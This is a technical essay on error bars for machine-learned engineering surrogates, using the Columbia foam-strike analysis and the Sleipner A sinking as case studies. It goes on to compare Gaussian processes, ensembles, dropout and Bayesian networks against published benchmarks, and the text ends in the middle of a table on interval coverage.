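The foam had in fact struck the front edge of the wing, which is made of panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a different heat-resistant material. For these panels the team used a similar formula, which engineers had checked in 1984 with cylinders of ice 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long. It indicated that debris would penetrate at impact angles above 15 degrees. In one scenario in the team's trajectory analysis, debris hit the panels at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the team judged that it would not penetrate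 at angles up to 21 degrees. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this extrapolation, but the team did not analyze the panels further.

Density was a poor guide here because the foam block, though less dense than the ice, was more than twenty times as heavy as one of the ice cylinders. At 2.4 pounds per cubic foot, a block of 1,200 cubic inches weighs about 1.7 pounds, while one of the cylinders weighs less than 0.1 pounds.

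On 24 January the team presented its findings to Don McCormack, the manager of the engineering support room. The engineers stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit and that Crater was being used far outside its database. An hour later McCormack summarised the work orally for the Mission Management Team, which ran the flight. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the debris size, point of impact and angle, but the transcript contains nothing about Crater's tested range. He reported no safety-of-flight issue, and the official minutes did not mention the foam. The Board concluded that neither group of managers received a full account of the assumptions and their uncertainties.

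### What an error bar could have changed

The Board wrote that engineering solutions for management "should have included a quantifiable range of uncertainty and risk analysis," and that suitable tools were readily available and in routine use. NASA later issued a standard for models and simulations. Whether a numerical range would have saved the crew depends on how the engineers would have calculated it and what managers would have done with it.

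An error bar fitted to the existing tests could have made matters worse. In those tests the real damage was always shallower than predicted, at least within certain limits, so a statistical correction would have lowered the estimate. The resulting interval might have had excellent coverage for small projectiles, but for the foam it would have given unjustified numerical support to the team's optimistic judgement.

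A useful error bar would have had to include the error from extrapolation. The Board says that Crater's precision outside its validated limits is unknown, so a realistic range for the foam damage would have been very wide, probably from a shallow gouge to a burn-through. Managers still could not have told whether the shuttle was safe, but they would have seen that the analysis could not rule out a disaster and that they needed pictures of the wing.

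The engineers already wanted images. Rodney Rocha, the team's NASA co-chair, described the uncertainty in words on 21 January, writing that without better images the answers might have a wide spread, "ranging from acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible." NASA personnel made three requests for images, and managers dropped them after looking for someone with a "mandatory" need. The engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe before they could get the images they needed to assess its safety.

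An error estimate alone would probably not have changed the decision. Managers already believed that foam was a maintenance problem, and Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, said there was not much anyone could do about damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave organisational causes as much weight as the physical cause. An error bar on tile damage would also have concerned the wrong part of the wing, since the briefings to managers barely mentioned the carbon panels.

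Still, a wide uncertainty range might have helped the engineers show the "mandatory need" they were asked to demonstrate. The Board considered a rescue challenging but feasible if managers had established the damage before the seventh day of the flight. In a study for the Board, NASA found that Columbia's crew could have stretched their supplies until 15 February, and that ground staff working around the clock could have had the shuttle Atlantis ready for launch by 10 February.

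### The Sleipner A platform

Columbia's engineers had no quick way to find out how wrong Crater was, but a simple calculation would probably have exposed the error behind the loss of the Norwegian gas platform Sleipner A.

The concrete base of the Sleipner A platform sank in the Gandsfjord, near Stavanger, on 23 August 1991. According to Lindberg's *Sleipner A GBS*, the builders had lowered it almost completely under water for its final pressure tests when people on board heard a loud bang at 05:49. The Norwegian research organisation SINTEF reports that the impact registered 3.0 on the Richter scale, left only debris on the seabed at 220 metres, and caused a total economic loss of about $700 million.

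The base was a cluster of round concrete cells, each 12 metres across. Where three cells meet, they enclose a small triangular space called a tricell. The tricells were open at the top and filled with seawater once the cells went under, so their walls had to resist the water pressure. Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) reported that the operator, Statoil, had traced the sinking to the failure of a tricell. The builder, Norwegian Contractors, reached the same main conclusion in its own investigation. Its tests of eight full-scale sections then confirmed the cause, according to *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018).

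The designers' finite-element model represented the tricells too crudely and, according to SINTEF, underestimated the shear stress by 47%. The true shear stress was therefore about $1/0.53$, or 1.9, times the calculated value. A safety factor of 1.5, like the bracket's, would not have covered that error.

The wall that failed had no stirrups, the steel loops that help concrete resist shear, because the low shear values from the analysis had suggested that it did not need them. The builders had also made some of the other reinforcing bars too short. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform* reports that either continuing the stirrups higher up the wall or lengthening those bars by about half a metre would have let the tricell withstand roughly another 20 metres of water.

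Two ordinary checks would have revealed the problem. One is to repeat the analysis with smaller elements and see whether the answer changes. In the exercise *NBC Number 06* (2016), NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, asks readers to refine a basic tricell model in this way. The other is to estimate the tricell shear by hand. NAFEMS points out that an experienced engineer can often predict where the critical sections are.

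The hand calculation takes one line. A wall of length $\ell$ under uniform pressure $q$ carries a total load of $q\ell$ per metre of height. By symmetry, each end takes half:

$$V = \frac{q\,\ell}{2}$$

With invented values of 600 kPa and 4 metres, the shear at each end is 1,200 kN per metre. A model with Sleipner's error would have given about 640. The formula does not depend on the stiffness of the concrete or the size of the elements, so an engineer who compared the two numbers would have known at once that the model was wrong.

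A surrogate trained on runs of that finite-element model would have reproduced the error, and held-back runs would not have revealed it.

### Harm from learned surrogates

Neither accident involved a learned surrogate. It is harder to say whether learned surrogates have caused comparable harm, because many mistakes would leave no public trace. If an engineer checks the design a surrogate ranks best with the solver and finds that it fails, the company loses some time and has little reason to publish the result. Lei and colleagues did publish such an error from their wing optimisation, but they were doing research. To trace an accident to a surrogate, investigators would also need records showing that a critical number came from the surrogate and not from the solver.

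Even a record with no known failures would be weak evidence of safety. If engineers had made $n$ independent safety decisions with surrogates and none had led to a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate $p$ would be the solution of $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which is about $3/n$. That limit would be about 1% after 300 decisions and 0.1% after 3,000. Nobody publishes $n$ for surrogates, but it may be small, since most organisations in SimScale's survey described their deployment as limited. The calculation also assumes that every failure would be discovered.

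The same lack of data makes it impossible to say that learned surrogates are more dangerous than older models. Crater and the Sleipner analysis show that unknown errors in approximate models can contribute to disasters, but not how often they do. Investigators chose these cases because something had gone wrong.

### Overstated performance in published research

Research papers are a more accessible source of evidence because other researchers can repeat the comparisons. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed work on partial differential equations, the type of equation that flow and stress solvers solve. It covered 82 papers that used machine learning on fluid problems and compared its speed with that of a standard solver. Of these, 76 claimed that machine learning did better.

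McGreivy and Hakim judged each of the 76 claims by two rules. The comparison had to be at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard solver had to be efficient for the problem. The first rule matters because any solver can run faster if the user accepts a larger error. Suppose a surrogate takes one second with 5% error, while a solver takes 1,000 seconds with 0.1% error. If the same solver reaches 5% error in two seconds on a coarser grid, the surrogate is only twice as fast at equal accuracy, rather than 1,000 times as fast.

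Of the 76 papers, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, 2 were doubtful and 14 made a fair comparison. Those 14 tended to report smaller improvements.

McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger standard solvers. The standard solver beat the machine-learning method in seven of them. For the most-cited paper of the ten, an advantage of up to 1,000 times shrank to 7 times. The method in the second most-cited paper had appeared 24 times faster but was 10 times slower than the stronger solver.

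McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers leave out bad results. In a random sample of papers, 232 abstracts mentioned positive or negative results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results and none mentioned only negative ones. Among the 76 papers that claimed an advantage, 80% reported it in the abstract. The comparison group was 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, a method that researchers know to be slower than standard solvers for this kind of problem. Only 8% of these papers mentioned relative speed in the abstract, and only 12% mentioned it anywhere. McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence of reporting bias, but not proof.

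The review has limits that matter for structural engineering. It excluded solid mechanics and surrogates that predict overall quantities, so the bracket's peak stress would be outside its scope on both counts. It also covered only papers available by April 2023, and it measured speed, not safety. Its warning about equal accuracy is the main part that still applies.

Johannes Brandstetter, lead author on one of the ten papers McGreivy and Hakim re-examined, replied in the same journal with *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers* (2024). He accepted that fair comparison is a challenge but still called the approach promising, and he argued that the field needs stronger benchmark problems.

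Later work with stronger comparisons found more mixed results. Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, compared neural operators (networks that map whole input fields to output fields) with well-chosen solvers on three problems: flow through porous ground, a swirling two-dimensional flow, and the air pressure on vehicle surfaces. They left out the computation needed for training, a choice that favours the networks. At low to moderate accuracy, the networks were substantially faster on all three problems. At high accuracy, the standard solvers performed better on all three, and adding training data or enlarging the networks brought diminishing returns. Performance could also vary substantially between inputs, and Huang and Stuart concluded that reliable use will require uncertainty estimates and ways to detect inaccurate predictions.

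Training costs can also cancel the advantage in speed. With the cost terms that Huang and Stuart define, a surrogate breaks even after this number of uses:

$$N^* = \frac{C_{\text{data}} + C_{\text{train}}}{C_{\text{solver}} - C_{\text{infer}}}$$

The break-even number of uses is the time spent on the training runs and the training itself, divided by the time saved on each use. For the bracket, 200 solver runs of twenty minutes plus an hour of training gives about 203 uses. The number can be far higher where the solver is already fast. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, measured more than 30,000 uses for errors below 1% on the porous-ground problem. They also calculated that a 440-fold speedup per use in one well-known application fell to about 1.5-fold over the whole workflow. Breaking even is less of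 a concern for slow structural simulations than for the quick test problems that many papers use.

Huang and colleagues' attempt to reproduce published accuracy is more relevant to safety. Using the original code for one type of network, they obtained mean squared errors 1.8 to 40 times the published values on every non-trivial case, so the typical error, taken as the square root, was 1.3 to 6.3 times the published one. Their version of another network, however, did better than its original paper had reported. If the published error for the bracket's surrogate were 5 MPa and the real error were 6.3 times that, an engineer who accepted the published figure would calculate a failure probability of 0.0008 instead of about 0.08.

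## How error bars are computed for a surrogate

A Gaussian process computes a surrogate's error bar from the distance between a new design and the solver runs, while ensembles and dropout compute it from the disagreement among several versions of a network. Engineers can also train a network to predict the size of its own errors. All of these methods normally use only the solver runs, so their error bars don't cover the solver's own errors, such as the error from assuming that the bracket's pin load is evenly spread.

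### Gaussian processes

Engineers have built surrogates with Gaussian processes, also known as kriging, since the early 2000s. The analyst treats the unknown stress function as random and makes two starting assumptions: how widely the stress varies across designs, and how similar it tends to be for neighbouring designs. A function known as the kernel expresses both. The most common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

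$$k(x, x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_f$ is the assumed spread of the output, and the length scale $\ell$ is roughly the distance over which the output stays similar. The inputs need a common scale first, because a millimetre of thickness and a newton of load are not comparable.

Suppose $N$ solver runs gave the results $y$, measured from the assumed average. Let $K$ be the $N \times N$ matrix of kernel values between pairs of runs, and $k_x$ the list of kernel values between a new design $x$ and each run. In the form that Nemani and colleagues give, the prediction and its variance are

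$$\mu(x) = k_x^{T}\left(K + \sigma_n^2 I\right)^{-1} y$$

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^{T}\left(K + \sigma_n^2 I\right)^{-1} k_x$$

The noise variance $\sigma_n^2$ is zero for a deterministic solver, although analysts often add a tiny value to keep the matrix inversion stable. The prediction at $x$ is a weighted sum of the solver results. Its variance is the variance assumed before any runs, minus the part explained by the runs.

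With a single run, $\sigma_f = 1$, $\ell = 1$ and no noise, the formulas for a design at distance $r$ from that run become

$$\mu = e^{-r^2/2}\, y, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{1 - e^{-r^2}}$$

The standard deviation is zero at the run itself, 0.47 at distance 0.5, 0.80 at distance 1 and 0.99 at distance 2. For the bracket, suppose the assumed average is 250 MPa with a spread of 40 MPa, and the one solver run returned 290 MPa. At distance 0.5 the surrogate predicts 285 MPa with a standard deviation of 19 MPa. At distance 2 it predicts 255 MPa with a standard deviation of 40 MPa, which is close to what the analyst assumed before running the solver.

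The formula for $\sigma$ does not include the result $y$, so the error bars would be the same if the solver had returned 400 MPa. A surprising result changes them only if the analyst then refits $\sigma_f$ and $\ell$.

The error bar also stops growing at $\sigma_f$, while the real error may keep rising as the design moves further from the runs. If the stress climbs steeply as the hole approaches the edge of the plate, the surrogate may be wrong by 150 MPa there with an error bar of only 40 MPa. Nemani and colleagues note that Gaussian processes were meant for interpolation, so the problem comes partly from using them to extrapolate.

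### How much depends on the kernel

In the one-run example, doubling the length scale cuts the standard deviation at distance 0.5 from 0.47 to 0.25. Keeping the length scale at 1 but switching to the Matérn-3/2 kernel, which assumes a rougher function, raises the standard deviation from 0.47 to 0.62. The analyst's assumptions can therefore change the error bar by a factor of two or more even when the data stay the same.

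Software usually picks $\sigma_f$ and $\ell$ by maximising the probability of the observed results, a criterion that favours a close fit and penalises complexity. With few runs, quite different length scales may fit almost equally well. The usual procedure keeps only the best one and treats it as known, so the error bar leaves out the uncertainty about the kernel.

How well kernels fit the available data does not show which one to trust far from that data. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, trained models of compressor wear in a ship's gas turbine on speeds up to 21 knots and tested them at 24 to 27 knots. With the squared-exponential kernel, the 95% intervals contained every true value but were twice as wide as the full range of the data. Matérn kernels, which had scored better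 on held-out data from the lower speeds, gave narrower intervals that contained only 80% of the true values. But for the heating demand of buildings with more glazing than any in the training data, switching to a Matérn kernel raised coverage from 8% to 48%.

The other limit is scale. Fitting takes time proportional to $N^3$ and memory proportional to $N^2$, so ten times as many runs take a thousand times as long. Nemani and colleagues consider the method efficient only below about 10 inputs and 5,000 training points. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives a slightly higher rule of thumb of 10 to 20 inputs for a smooth function and a computationally demanding simulator. The bracket, with three inputs and 200 runs, is an ideal case. The method is usually less suitable for surrogates that predict whole fields from detailed shapes. *GeoQ*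 (2026), a study of error estimates for scientific surrogates, used Gaussian processes only on its low-dimensional test problems.

### Gaussian processes on learned features

One way around the scale limit is to have a neural network compress the input into a short list of features, $h(x)$, and apply the Gaussian process to those features. The kernel, called a deep kernel, then measures distance between $h(x)$ and $h(x')$ instead of between the designs themselves. To reduce computation, the process usually compares each new design with a limited set of representative points rather than with every training run.

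The weakness, usually called feature collapse, is that the network is trained to find features that predict the output, and these may leave out whatever makes a design unusual. Suppose all 200 training brackets had nearly the same corner rounding. The network could ignore the rounding without losing accuracy. A bracket with a sharp corner would then get the same features as a familiar one, and the same small error bar. Tangsali and colleagues point out that the Gaussian process then has no distance signal from which to increase its variance.

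A remedy is to require that distances survive the compression, at least roughly:

$$L_1 \lVert x - x' \rVert \le \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \le L_2 \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

The lower bound keeps different designs apart, and the upper bound stops tiny changes from producing large jumps. The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) enforces the upper bound by limiting how far each layer can stretch its input. It relies on shortcut connections, which carry the input forward, for the lower bound.

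Nemani and colleagues tested the idea on an invented function of two variables, with 800 training points in two separate clusters and 200 test points far from both. The ordinary Gaussian process and SNGP both gave high uncertainty at the distant points. A deep kernel without the distance constraint gave low uncertainty there, as did dropout and an ensemble. But because SNGP preserves distance, it may also give a wide error bar for a good prediction when the input is unusual in a way that doesn't affect the stress.

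### Networks that output their own variance

A network can also have two outputs for each design, a predicted stress $\hat\mu$ and a predicted variance $\hat\sigma^2$. Training then minimises the following loss, summed over the solver runs:

$$L = \frac{1}{2}\log \hat\sigma^2 + \frac{(s - \hat\mu)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2}$$

The first term penalises wide error bars, and the second penalises error bars that are narrow compared with the actual error. For a prediction that is off by 20 MPa, the loss is 4.3 if the network outputs a standard deviation of 10 MPa, 3.5 if it outputs 20 and 3.8 if it outputs 40. The loss is therefore lowest when the standard deviation matches the typical size of the network's errors on similar designs.

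A network that outputs its own error bar learns to set it from its errors on the training runs. A flexible network can pass almost exactly through 200 deterministic results, and the loss is then lowest when the error bar is close to zero. Analysts can limit this problem by stopping training early, but the loss still does not constrain the variance in regions without runs.

With a deterministic solver, the variance output measures only the misfit that remains after training. It leaves out the uncertainty that arises where the training runs only weakly constrain the prediction. Lawal and colleagues tested a related method, NGBoost, which uses decision trees to predict a mean and a variance. Its 95% intervals had 88% coverage under familiar conditions and 40% under very different ones, the lowest of the 11 methods that always returned an interval.

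### Ensembles

To build an ensemble, the engineer trains the same network several times on the same runs, with different random starting weights and a different random order of the data. Each network then makes its own prediction. Their average $\bar\mu$ serves as the prediction and their spread as the error bar. If each of the $M$ networks also outputs a variance, the total is

$$\bar\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \hat\sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \left(\hat\mu_m - \bar\mu\right)^2$$

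The first sum is the average variance that the networks report, and the second is their disagreement, which stands for epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose five networks predict 236, 238, 241, 241 and 244 MPa for a bracket. The average is 240 MPa and the standard deviation is about 3 MPa. If the solver returns 260 MPa, all five predictions are far too low, and the average is off by more than six standard deviations.

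A little algebra explains how this can happen. Each prediction can be written as $\hat\mu_m = s + b + e_m$, where $s$ is the solver's value, $b$ is an error that all the networks share and $e_m$ is an error particular to network $m$. Subtracting the average prediction removes $b$:

$$\hat\mu_m - \bar\mu = e_m - \bar e$$

The spread between the five networks' predictions is the same whether their shared error is zero or 100 MPa. Shared errors are likely, because the networks have the same structure and are trained on the same runs. If no run combines a thin plate with a large hole, all five may fill the gap with a similar smooth curve. The spread reflects the effect of imperfect optimisation fairly directly, but reflects the effect of missing runs only where the networks fill the gap differently.

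In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, for example, Chavare (2026) trained ten networks on 85 simulations of a steel bumper beam hitting a barrier, which differed only in two sheet thicknesses. The quantity of interest was the displacement of one point on the front of the beam over 101 time steps, with a peak of roughly 180 mm. Nine networks had almost identical test errors of about 2.5%, while the tenth trained badly and had an error of 6.7%.

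A band of two standard deviations either side of the average should contain the solver's result about 95% of the time. On five held-out simulations it did so only 42% of the time. In two of them, the networks agreed so closely that the band was 2 to 4 mm wide and contained the solver's curve at only 5% or 6% of the time steps. In the other three, the tenth network performed badly and disagreed with the rest, which widened the band to 10 or 11 mm and raised coverage to about two-thirds. Chavare's table lists a sheet thickness for those three beams slightly above the study's stated range, which could explain the disagreement unless the table contains a misprint.

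Small ensembles have another problem, since a spread calculated from a few numbers is imprecise. Tangsali and colleagues give the relative standard error of a standard deviation from $S$ independent, bell-shaped samples as approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(S-1)}}$$

An error bar computed as the standard deviation of several predictions has a relative standard error of about 35% for five networks and 16% for 20 samples. If the correct error bar for the bracket were 20 MPa, five networks could easily give 13 MPa. The calculated failure probability would then be 0.006 instead of 0.023.

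### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout was originally a way to stop networks from fitting their training data too closely. It switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout also does this when the network makes predictions. The engineer runs the same design through the network perhaps 20 or 50 times, then uses the average of the results as the prediction and their spread as the error bar. The method requires only one trained network and a few extra lines of code, which helps explain its popularity.

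The difficulty is that the spread depends on the dropout rate $p$, the probability of switching off a unit. Suppose the last layer of a network adds 100 contributions of 2.4 MPa each to reach 240 MPa. If the software drops each contribution with probability $p$ and scales up the rest to keep the average at 240, the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p} \times 100 \times 2.4^2} = 24\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} \text{ MPa}$$

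The formula gives 8 MPa at a dropout rate of 0.1 and 12 MPa at a rate of 0.2. It does not include the number of solver runs or the distance to the nearest one. In a real network, the weights adapt to the dropout during training, so the rate affects the result less directly, but still strongly. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) raises this as an objection to the Bayesian interpretation of dropout, because a credible estimate of what the data leave uncertain should depend on the data rather than on a hand-picked rate.

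Concrete dropout partly addresses the objection by learning a separate dropout rate for each layer during training. Chavare applied it to the bumper beam, where all 25 dropout layers started at a rate of 0.10 and ended between about 0.08 and 0.14. With 50 passes, the band contained the solver's curve at every time step in all five held-out simulations, and its average width was about 14 mm. The predictions were less accurate than the ensemble's, with an average error of 4.5% compared with 2.9%.

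Chavare concludes that dropout was well calibrated and that ensembles do not deserve their reputation as the default choice. The first conclusion has weaker support. Two-standard-deviation bands that contain every value may be too wide, and the 505 time steps come from only five crashes, so they are far from independent. The method also still has a parameter that must be set by hand, the weight of the loss term that keeps the dropout rates away from zero and one. On car aerodynamics, Tangsali and colleagues found that, before any rescaling, concrete dropout gave narrower bands and lower coverage than an ensemble.

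### Bayesian neural networks

Ensembles and dropout both try to find out which other networks would also have been compatible with the solver runs. A Bayesian neural network addresses this question directly. The analyst assigns a prior probability to every possible set of weights $\theta$ and updates it with the data $D$:

$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)$$

The prediction is an average over all sets of weights, in proportion to their updated probability, and the spread is the error bar.

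Nobody can calculate the updated distribution of the weights exactly for a network of realistic size. Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws weights from that distribution by a long random walk, gives the closest approximation. Nemani and colleagues report that even its advanced forms have handled only hundreds of parameters. Chavare's bumper-beam network has about six million.

Variational inference is faster. It replaces the true distribution with a simpler one, usually an independent bell curve for each weight, and adjusts the curves to fit it as closely as possible. This doubles the number of parameters and ignores any relationship between weights. In the test with two clusters of training points, the estimated uncertainty rose outside the clusters, but between them it was nearly as low as at the training points. An engineer with runs on small and large brackets would therefore get little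 warning that predictions for medium ones might be unreliable.

The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network and uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how far the weights could move without making the fit much worse. Analysts often apply it only to the last layer to save time. The error bar then covers uncertainty in how the network combines its features, but not the possibility that the features are wrong. *Geometry-Aware Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Operator Learning* (2026) describes another shortcut, SWAG, which treats the weights that a network passes through during a single training run as samples.

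Choosing a prior for a Bayesian neural network is a problem even with unlimited computing power. An engineer may have a sensible opinion about the peak stress in a bracket but not about the value of one weight among six million. Analysts usually choose a bell curve because it is convenient. An unsuitable prior or network structure can produce misleading error bars even when the calculation is flawless, as can the wrong kernel in a Gaussian process.

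### Two case studies from 2023

Nemani and colleagues compared several of these methods on the remaining life of batteries and jet engines. The battery study covered 169 lithium-ion cells. The models used data from each cell's first 100 charging cycles, when most cells show little wear, to predict how many cycles it would last. The training set had 41 cells, and the rest formed three test batches, of which the second and third differed significantly from the training cells. The ensemble had 15 networks, and dropout used 15 passes at a rate of 0.1.

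The engine study used simulated histories of nine turbofan engines, six for training and three for testing. It left out the Gaussian process because the dataset was too large. In the table, the calibration gap is the average difference between stated confidence and observed frequency. Each cell lists results for the three battery batches or the three test engines, in order.

| Method | Battery error (cycles) | Battery calibration gap (%) | Engine error (cycles) | Engine calibration gap (%) |
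|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 137, 205, 184 | 10.5, 13.5, 9.8 | 8.5, 7.4, 4.8 | 15.1, 5.8, 14.9 |
| Dropout | 150, 194, 195 | 24.4, 9.5, 22.6 | 10.0, 11.5, 8.2 | 19.6, 25.1, 11.5 |
| SNGP | 148, 249, 259 | 21.5, 12.7, 9.3 | 8.9, 9.3, 6.8 | 15.9, 13.0, 8.5 |
| Gaussian process | 141, 319, 407 | 6.9, 10.4, 8.0 | Not tested | Not tested |

In the engine study, Nemani and colleagues judged the ensemble best overall and placed SNGP slightly ahead of dropout. In the battery study, they rated the ensemble above dropout but found the Gaussian process closest to ideal calibration on the test batches. The ensemble was the most accurate on five of the six test sets, but it had the smallest calibration gap on only two. On the third engine, its gap was the largest of all. The Gaussian process had the smallest gap on two of the three battery batches, even though its predictions for the third batch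 were off by about 400 cycles. Its error bars were wide enough to reflect that error.

The comparison also favoured the ensemble because each of its networks had a variance output. The dropout network predicted only a single number, so its error bar came entirely from the spread between passes. Nemani and colleagues attribute much of the ensemble's advantage to the variance outputs, so dropout with a variance output might have performed closer to the ensemble. They also caution that tuning each method separately could have changed the results.

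### Comparisons from 2026

Later comparisons have not confirmed a general ranking. Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods, each tuned separately, on seven engineering datasets, including ones on concrete strength and yacht hull resistance. Under familiar conditions, the 95% intervals from ensembles, dropout and variational Bayesian networks each averaged 96% coverage, and those from Gaussian processes averaged 93%. Under very different conditions, coverage fell to 60% for ensembles, 65% for dropout, 54% for Bayesian networks and 70% for Gaussian processes.

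A test that combined coverage and width showed no significant difference between the methods in either setting, although seven datasets are too few to detect a modest difference. Under unfamiliar conditions, the ensemble's intervals were too narrow, but they still tended to be wider where the errors were larger. They could therefore help an engineer choose which designs to check with the solver.

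Neural operators, the networks that predict whole fields, are often too large for plain Gaussian processes and expensive to train repeatedly. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Operator PDE Surrogates*, propose adding random disturbances only to the first layer, which turns the input into internal features. In one of their networks this layer has 128 of about 1.2 million parameters. They tested two versions on flow through porous ground, after rescaling the bands on held-out data:

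| Method | Coverage | Average band width (normalised) | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout throughout the network | 99.0% | 2.34 | 11 minutes |
| Laplace approximation | 86.9% | 0.77 | 11 minutes |
| Ensemble | 99.8% | 1.73 | More than 100 minutes |
| Dropout in the first layer | 99.9% | 2.73 | 10.5 minutes |
| Bell-shaped noise in the first layer | 99.7% | 2.03 | 10.5 minutes |

Song and colleagues describe their bands as tighter than those of common alternatives, but on this problem the ensemble's bands were narrower than both of theirs at nearly the same coverage. Their method's advantage here is that it takes about a tenth of the time. In a test on the flow around 100 unfamiliar car shapes, first-layer dropout reached 95% coverage, compared with 78% for dropout throughout the network. That test did not include an ensemble, and training a single network took about six hours.

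It is surprising that disturbing 0.01% of the parameters works, because the method treats everything after the first layer as exactly right. Song and colleagues argue from experiments that disturbing the later layers mostly produces errors unlike the real ones. The rescaling also helps, because it sets the overall width of the bands whatever the source of the disturbance.

### What the methods cost

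The computing time for error bars hardly matters for a small surrogate like the bracket's, because the 200 solver runs take about 67 hours and fitting a Gaussian process or ten small networks adds very little. Nemani and colleagues rated the computation needed to train ensembles as low, which was reasonable for their battery networks of about 113,000 parameters. For large field surrogates, training can take a lot of computing time, and the number of passes per prediction matters when an optimiser evaluates thousands of designs.

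| Method | Training cost | Cost per prediction | Uncertainty reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | One fit, with time proportional to $N^3$ | One evaluation | Epistemic, plus aleatory if the data are noisy |
| Gaussian process on learned features | One training run, more complex than usual | One evaluation | Often only a total; some versions separate epistemic uncertainty from remaining misfit |
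| Network with a variance output | One training run | One pass | Aleatory, or remaining misfit for a deterministic solver |
| Ensemble | One training run per network, often 5 to 15 | One pass per network | Epistemic, plus aleatory or misfit if the networks output a variance |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One training run | Often 20 to 50 passes | Epistemic, unless the network also outputs a variance |
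| Bayesian network, Markov chain Monte Carlo | Very high; practical only for small networks | One pass per sampled set of weights | Epistemic, plus aleatory if the model includes noise |
| Bayesian network, variational inference | One training run with twice the parameters | One pass per sampled set of weights, for example 100 | Epistemic, plus aleatory if the model includes noise |
| Laplace approximation | One training run plus a curvature calculation | One or more passes, depending on the version | Epistemic, often for the last layer only |

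## How error bars are checked and corrected

An error bar comes from a model, so it can be wrong, just as the predicted stress can. To check error bars, engineers compare them with the actual errors on solver runs held back from training, and correct them where the two disagree. If an engineer instead trains a second neural network to predict the errors of the first, *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) points out that nothing guarantees the second network's estimates match the real errors. The engineer may then still lack a reliable error bar.

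### Five measures

For held-out bracket $i$ out of $N$, let $s_i$ be the solver's peak stress, $\hat s_i$ the surrogate's prediction and $\sigma_i$ the stated standard deviation. Coverage is the share of brackets for which

$$|s_i - \hat s_i| \le z\,\sigma_i$$

where $z$ is 1.645 for a 90% interval and 1.96 for a 95% interval, if the errors follow a bell curve. Coverage does not depend on how wide the intervals are or how far outside them the missed values lie. A method that gave 95% of brackets, picked at random, an infinitely wide interval and the rest an interval of zero width would have 95% coverage and be useless. The count is also noisy. If 190 of 200 intervals contain the solver's value, the true coverage could plausibly be anywhere from 91.0% to 97.6%. That range is a Clopper-Pearson interval, which Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues prefer because the usual approximation is poor for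 proportions close to one.

The root-mean-square standardised error compares each error with its own error bar:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{s_i-\hat s_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2}$$

A value near 1 is good. A higher value means the error bars are too small, and a lower value means they are too large. But the value can also be 1 when the error bars are too large for ordinary brackets and too small for critical ones, because the two average out. Giving every bracket the same error bar, equal to the surrogate's root-mean-square error, also produces a value of exactly 1.

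The negative log predictive density is the training loss for networks with a variance output, plus a constant, computed on held-out runs:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\frac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma_i^2)+\frac{(s_i-\hat s_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right]$$

A lower score is better. The score rewards accurate predictions and suitable error bars together, so it cannot show which of the two made a method better. Its zero point is arbitrary, since switching from megapascals to kilopascals adds 6.9. An error of six standard deviations adds 18 to the sum, so a single bad miss can dominate the score.

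Sharpness is the average width of the intervals, or the average $\sigma_i$. Narrower intervals are more useful, but width alone does not show whether they contain the true values.

Rank agreement measures whether the cases with the largest error bars also have the largest errors. The usual formula is Spearman's rank correlation. The engineer ranks the brackets once by $\sigma_i$ and once by $|s_i-\hat s_i|$, and takes the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks. If there are no ties,

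$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

Multiplying every error bar by ten leaves $\rho$ unchanged, so $\rho$ does not measure whether the error bars are the right size. Even with perfect error bars, $\rho$ would not reach 1, because a bracket with a wide error bar may have a small error by chance.

### Correct coverage without any warning

The following errors are invented. A positive error means that the surrogate's prediction is too low.

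| Bracket | Actual error (MPa) | Error bar, method A (MPa) | Error bar, method B (MPa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 13.4 | 2 |
| 2 | −3 | 13.4 | 3 |
| 3 | +4 | 13.4 | 4 |
| 4 | −5 | 13.4 | 6 |
| 5 | +6 | 13.4 | 7 |
| 6 | −7 | 13.4 | 8 |
| 7 | +9 | 13.4 | 5 |
| 8 | −12 | 13.4 | 15 |
| 9 | +20 | 13.4 | 25 |
| 10 | −32 | 13.4 | 40 |

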